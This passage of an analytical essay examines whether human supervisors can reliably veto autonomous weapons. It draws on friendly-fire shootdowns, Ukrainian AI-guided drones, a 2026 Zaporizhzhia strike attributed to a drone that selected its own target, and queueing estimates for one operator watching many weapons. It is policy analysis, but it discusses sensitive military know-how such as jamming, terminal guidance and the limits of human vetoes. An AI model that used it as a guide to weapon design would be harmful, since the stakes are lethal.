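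Later evidence suggests that the fighter was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident, who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites The Wall Street Journal's sources, who said a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* infers from video that the engagement took place within visual range, which makes the mistake harder to understand.

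In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service figures also counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That confirms the losses were friendly fire but does not establish how the mistake happened. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired the missiles and no automated air defense system was involved, so the case offers no lesson about supervisors who can veto an automated weapon's actions.

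### Old causes in the new cases

| | Tower 22 | Hessen | Gettysburg | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | No shot | Probably required consent | Probably required consent | Piloted fighter, according to unnamed sources |
| Last to act before firing | Nobody fired | Probably the crew | The captain | Probably the pilot |
| Where the error arose | Possibly identification | Identification and coordination | IFF, data links, communication and judgment | Unknown |
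| Time available | Unknown | Enough to ask allies | Unknown before the first shot; about a minute between shots | Unknown |
| Information that could have reversed the decision | Which drone was American | The Reaper's identity | The jets' tracks and the known IFF fault | Unknown; the F-15s may have been visible |

The Gettysburg incident repeated much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. In both cases, crews read a missing or unreliable IFF reply as evidence of a threat, and a warning about faulty equipment did not reach everyone who needed it. The Patriot crews in Kuwait had not heard about the false tracks in Jordan, and Gettysburg's new watch had not heard about a fault on its own ship. Separate units also had to share an air picture that their equipment could not reliably support.

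One shootdown does not prove that the Navy's reforms after 1988 failed. If Gettysburg's two missiles are among the 220 that the Navy had fired in the Red Sea by January 2025, about 1 percent were fired at friendly jets. That figure can't be fairly compared with Patriot's 18 percent in 2003, because the Navy counted missiles instead of engagements and faced far more hostile targets. Even so, a ship with the better displays and years of lessons from Vincennes can still lose the information they depend on.

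In none of the four cases is it confirmed that a supervisor failed to stop an automatic weapon, so they don't establish whether the Patriot or Navy repairs would make a supervisor's veto reliable. They do show where further repairs could help before an operator has only seconds to decide. One such repair is the IFF check after takeoff that the RAF's Strike Command wanted after losing the Tornado. Truman's strike jets had launched about six hours before Gettysburg fired. Checking each jet against the cruiser's own IFF equipment might have exposed the fault that evening, although an intermittent fault could have passed the test.

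## Whether the record applies to weapons that use machine learning

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx classify radar tracks using rules that people wrote, based on measurements such as speed and height. Some newer weapons instead use a machine learning model, trained on many labeled images, to estimate whether an object on camera is, for example, a tank. Nearly all the public evidence about supervisors comes from the older weapons, and it may not apply to weapons that recognize targets differently, attack on land or fly beyond radio range.

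### From written rules to trained models

An Aegis captain can read a doctrine statement and work out what will match it. In the earlier invented example, anyone who compared the six conditions with a low, silent friendly jet would have seen that the ship would fire at it. Nobody can check a trained model by reading it, because it stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers. A commander can still limit where the weapon flies, for how long, and what kinds of object it may attack, but cannot predict everything the model will label as a tank.

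He has to rely on tests. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. In September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa told a US congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical system's output, Military Times reported.

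The model may also change between missions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, explains that target-recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy finds new ways to evade them. A crew that has learned how one version fails may have to learn how the next one does.

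Written rules have surprised people too. In 2003, Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles matched a Tornado jet, but investigators could say afterwards which criteria to tighten. Chapa warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a more complex system reached a recommendation, which would make it harder for investigators to say what needs fixing.

### People and vehicles on land

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The shootdowns of airliners and friendly jets suggest that the sky is less orderly than he implies. Still, most aircraft have transponders and flight plans, which pedestrians lack.

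The September hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. The Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A weapon that uses machine learning could have correctly recognized two men with a machine gun and still attacked the wrong people. A supervisor watching through a drone's camera might also have missed the man's expression.

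Ramos's own mistake shows how human judgment can fail. During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

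Hesitation usually does less harm in a land attack than in air defense. A ship that holds fire against a real missile may lose sailors, while an attack drone that turns away often loses only a chance to strike. The Cipher Brief puts the price of such drones as low as $400. By the earlier formula, a veto helps only if *f*/*d*, the share of right shots a supervisor stops divided by the share of wrong shots they stop, is below a certain limit. If one intended attack in 100 is wrong and a missed threat does ten times as much harm as a wrong shot, the limit is about 0.001, which hardly anyone could meet. If, at the same error rate, a wrong attack does 50 times as much harm as a missed target, the limit is about 0.5, and even a mediocre supervisor would help. The argument from necessity is therefore weaker for attack drones than for a ship's guns, unless the target is about to attack someone.

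### What Ukraine has automated

Most machine learning in Ukrainian drones takes over after a person has chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that such drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. A National Guard programmer described what existed in April 2026 as "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and guidance in the last part of the flight (Euromaidan Press, *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

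Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target. According to Bondar's figures in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, software that flies the final 100 to 1,000 meters raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

| System | What the software does | What a person does | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance | Flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters | Chooses the target | Only while the link works |
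| Swarmer's drone groups | Deploys several drones; in one arrangement, also carries out the attacks | Selects the targets | Unclear after target selection |
| Octopus interceptor | Detects and destroys incoming drones | Sets the rules in advance | In principle, but it can fire within fractions of a second |

Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, has used its technology in combat since April 2024. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that nobody can yet trust it to judge whether a target is relevant. Bondar says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that she heard the same from every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to. Drones could already combine target recognition with autonomous flight, but commanders did not allow full autonomy because of false positives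 and wanted a person able to intervene.

Octopus is the exception in the table, and the one most like Phalanx. It attacks uncrewed aircraft over defended territory without a person approving each intercept, so the record of automatic air defense applies to it fairly directly.

For the other systems, the time available depends on how far away the drone recognizes its target. Bondar reports that this distance has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 meters in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36 seconds. That is enough time for some checks, if the drone can still send pictures back and receive an order to stop.

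If the link fails after a person has chosen a target and the drone has locked on to it, the drone is like a missile that nobody can abort. If the drone chooses its own targets and the operator has only a veto, losing the link takes him out of the loop. Designers could make the drone turn away whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. Many newer systems are instead built to stay on a target despite jamming, AP reports from an interview with the head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center.

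Fiber-optic drones keep their link to the operator through a thin cable, which gives the enemy no signal to jam. They make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A military that says jamming forces it to give up the veto should have to explain why it can't use a cable.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the drone's target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and drone experts who had examined wreckage, according to a summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

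The operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and it selected a target by itself near the end of the flight. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the drone's makers had reportedly trained the system to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

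No one seems to have had a veto over the drones. They had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting radio signals. A cable could have carried commands, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

It is less certain that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The stronger evidence is an Nvidia minicomputer whose unencrypted contents reportedly included terrain images and code listing the objects that the drone should attack. Ukrainian officials showed reporters this type of computer in two other drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing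 civilians, which depends on the Ukrainian findings being right.

Other reports make those findings plausible. Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described widespread use of autonomous Molniyas in the region. Ukrainian units told sUAS News that Russia typically launched up to ten at a time (*Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time*, 2026). But Serhii Beskrestnov, the defense ministry adviser who publicized the new version, said that autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing in both countries (Digi24, *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*). Ukraine has run its own tests in occupied Crimea against fuel depots and military equipment. Its former defense minister said these tests had killed no civilians, according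 to Digital Trends.

| | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mode | Apparently out of the loop |
| Last to act before the attack | A person chose the gas station; software reportedly chose the object |
| Where the error arose | The choice of a civilian site, then navigation around a building |
| Time available for a veto | Apparently none after launch |
| Information that could have reversed the decision | The presence of civilians, which a person could have expected before launch |

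If this account is right, the software looked for propane tanks at a gas station because people had trained it to and sent it there, not because it mistook one object for another. A supervisor with a working link might have noticed the building or the people nearby, but could have prevented the attack only if willing to overrule the choice of target. The case is good evidence that weapons without a human veto have reached the battlefield, but it is of little use for estimating how often their models misidentify objects.

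### One person watching ten weapons

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and automation lets each one operate more weapons. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a single operator in the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group runs five bomber drones. Developers of drone swarms hope that a few people will eventually control dozens or hundreds.

Suppose that one person watches ten weapons and each needs a decision about once a minute. That makes ten decisions a minute, or an average of six seconds for each. A supervisor who needs five seconds per decision seems to have a second to spare. But the decisions will not arrive at neat six-second intervals. If they come at random and he takes them in order, the average wait before he can start on one is

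*r* × *s* / [2 × (1 − *r*)]

where *s* is the time each decision takes and *r* is the share of his time that decisions fill. Here *r* is 5/6, and the average wait is 12.5 seconds.

| Weapons | Average interval between decisions | Average wait at 3 s per decision | Average wait at 5 s per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 | 6 s | 1.5 s | 12.5 s |
| 15 | 4 s | 4.5 s | Backlog keeps growing |
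| 20 | 3 s | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |

If each decision takes five seconds, doubling the number of weapons from five to ten makes the wait for the supervisor seven times as long. A drone that recognizes its target from 300 meters away would reach it in 11 seconds. In an average case, the supervisor would not yet have looked at the drone.

Drones that attack together are even harder to supervise. If all ten recognize targets 1 km away at the same moment, the supervisor has 36 seconds, enough to finish seven checks. The other three drones do not attack if the supervisor must consent to each attack, but they attack unchecked if the supervisor has only a veto.

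Operators have said little publicly about this kind of work. In *‘In war you can’t start over’*, three Ukrainian servicewomen told Ward about exhaustion and the pressure of deciding in seconds. Their jobs include reconnaissance and flying interceptors, so their accounts concern drone warfare in general and don't show how well anyone supervises several autonomous weapons. People in the MIT experiment struggled to notice when one of only four simulated drones needed attention, even though they were not exhausted or in danger.

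### Software that recommends targets

Some military software only recommends targets, so a person stays in the loop. Witnesses at the September hearing doubted that this was enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said the person approving often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could catch an error before it did harm.

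The old record supports her argument better than it supports most claims about vetoes. The crews that shot down the Tornado in 2003 and the Navy jet near USS Gettysburg in 2024 probably approved wrong targets, which is the failure she describes. To prevent this, she proposes testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can actually interrupt them.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to review past strikes to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. He also cautioned against blaming the software for rules that people set. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within that limit.

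### Why the old record may mislead in either direction

The record could make the newer weapons look safer than they are. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of settings than the older, more bounded systems were used in. A Phalanx gun encounters a few kinds of object at sea, and its crew can learn how it reacts to them. A camera over a town picks up far more kinds, and any of them might resemble a target in a way that no one tested. If ten drones carry the same model, they may also all make the same mistake within seconds. The supervisor would then have more errors to catch and less time to check each one.

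But several causes of the 2003 shootdowns were technical, and newer equipment could remove them. A shared air picture might have shown the isolated battery that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft returning to base. Software could also automatically warn a crew when a track's speed does not fit its label. Nobody checked this in time in the F/A-18 case. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and prioritize incoming drones and missiles.

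These improvements seem more promising for air defense than for attacks on land, because friendly aircraft can share their positions and civilians cannot. Even in air defense, the improvements depend on working equipment, and Gettysburg's equipment was unreliable in 2024.
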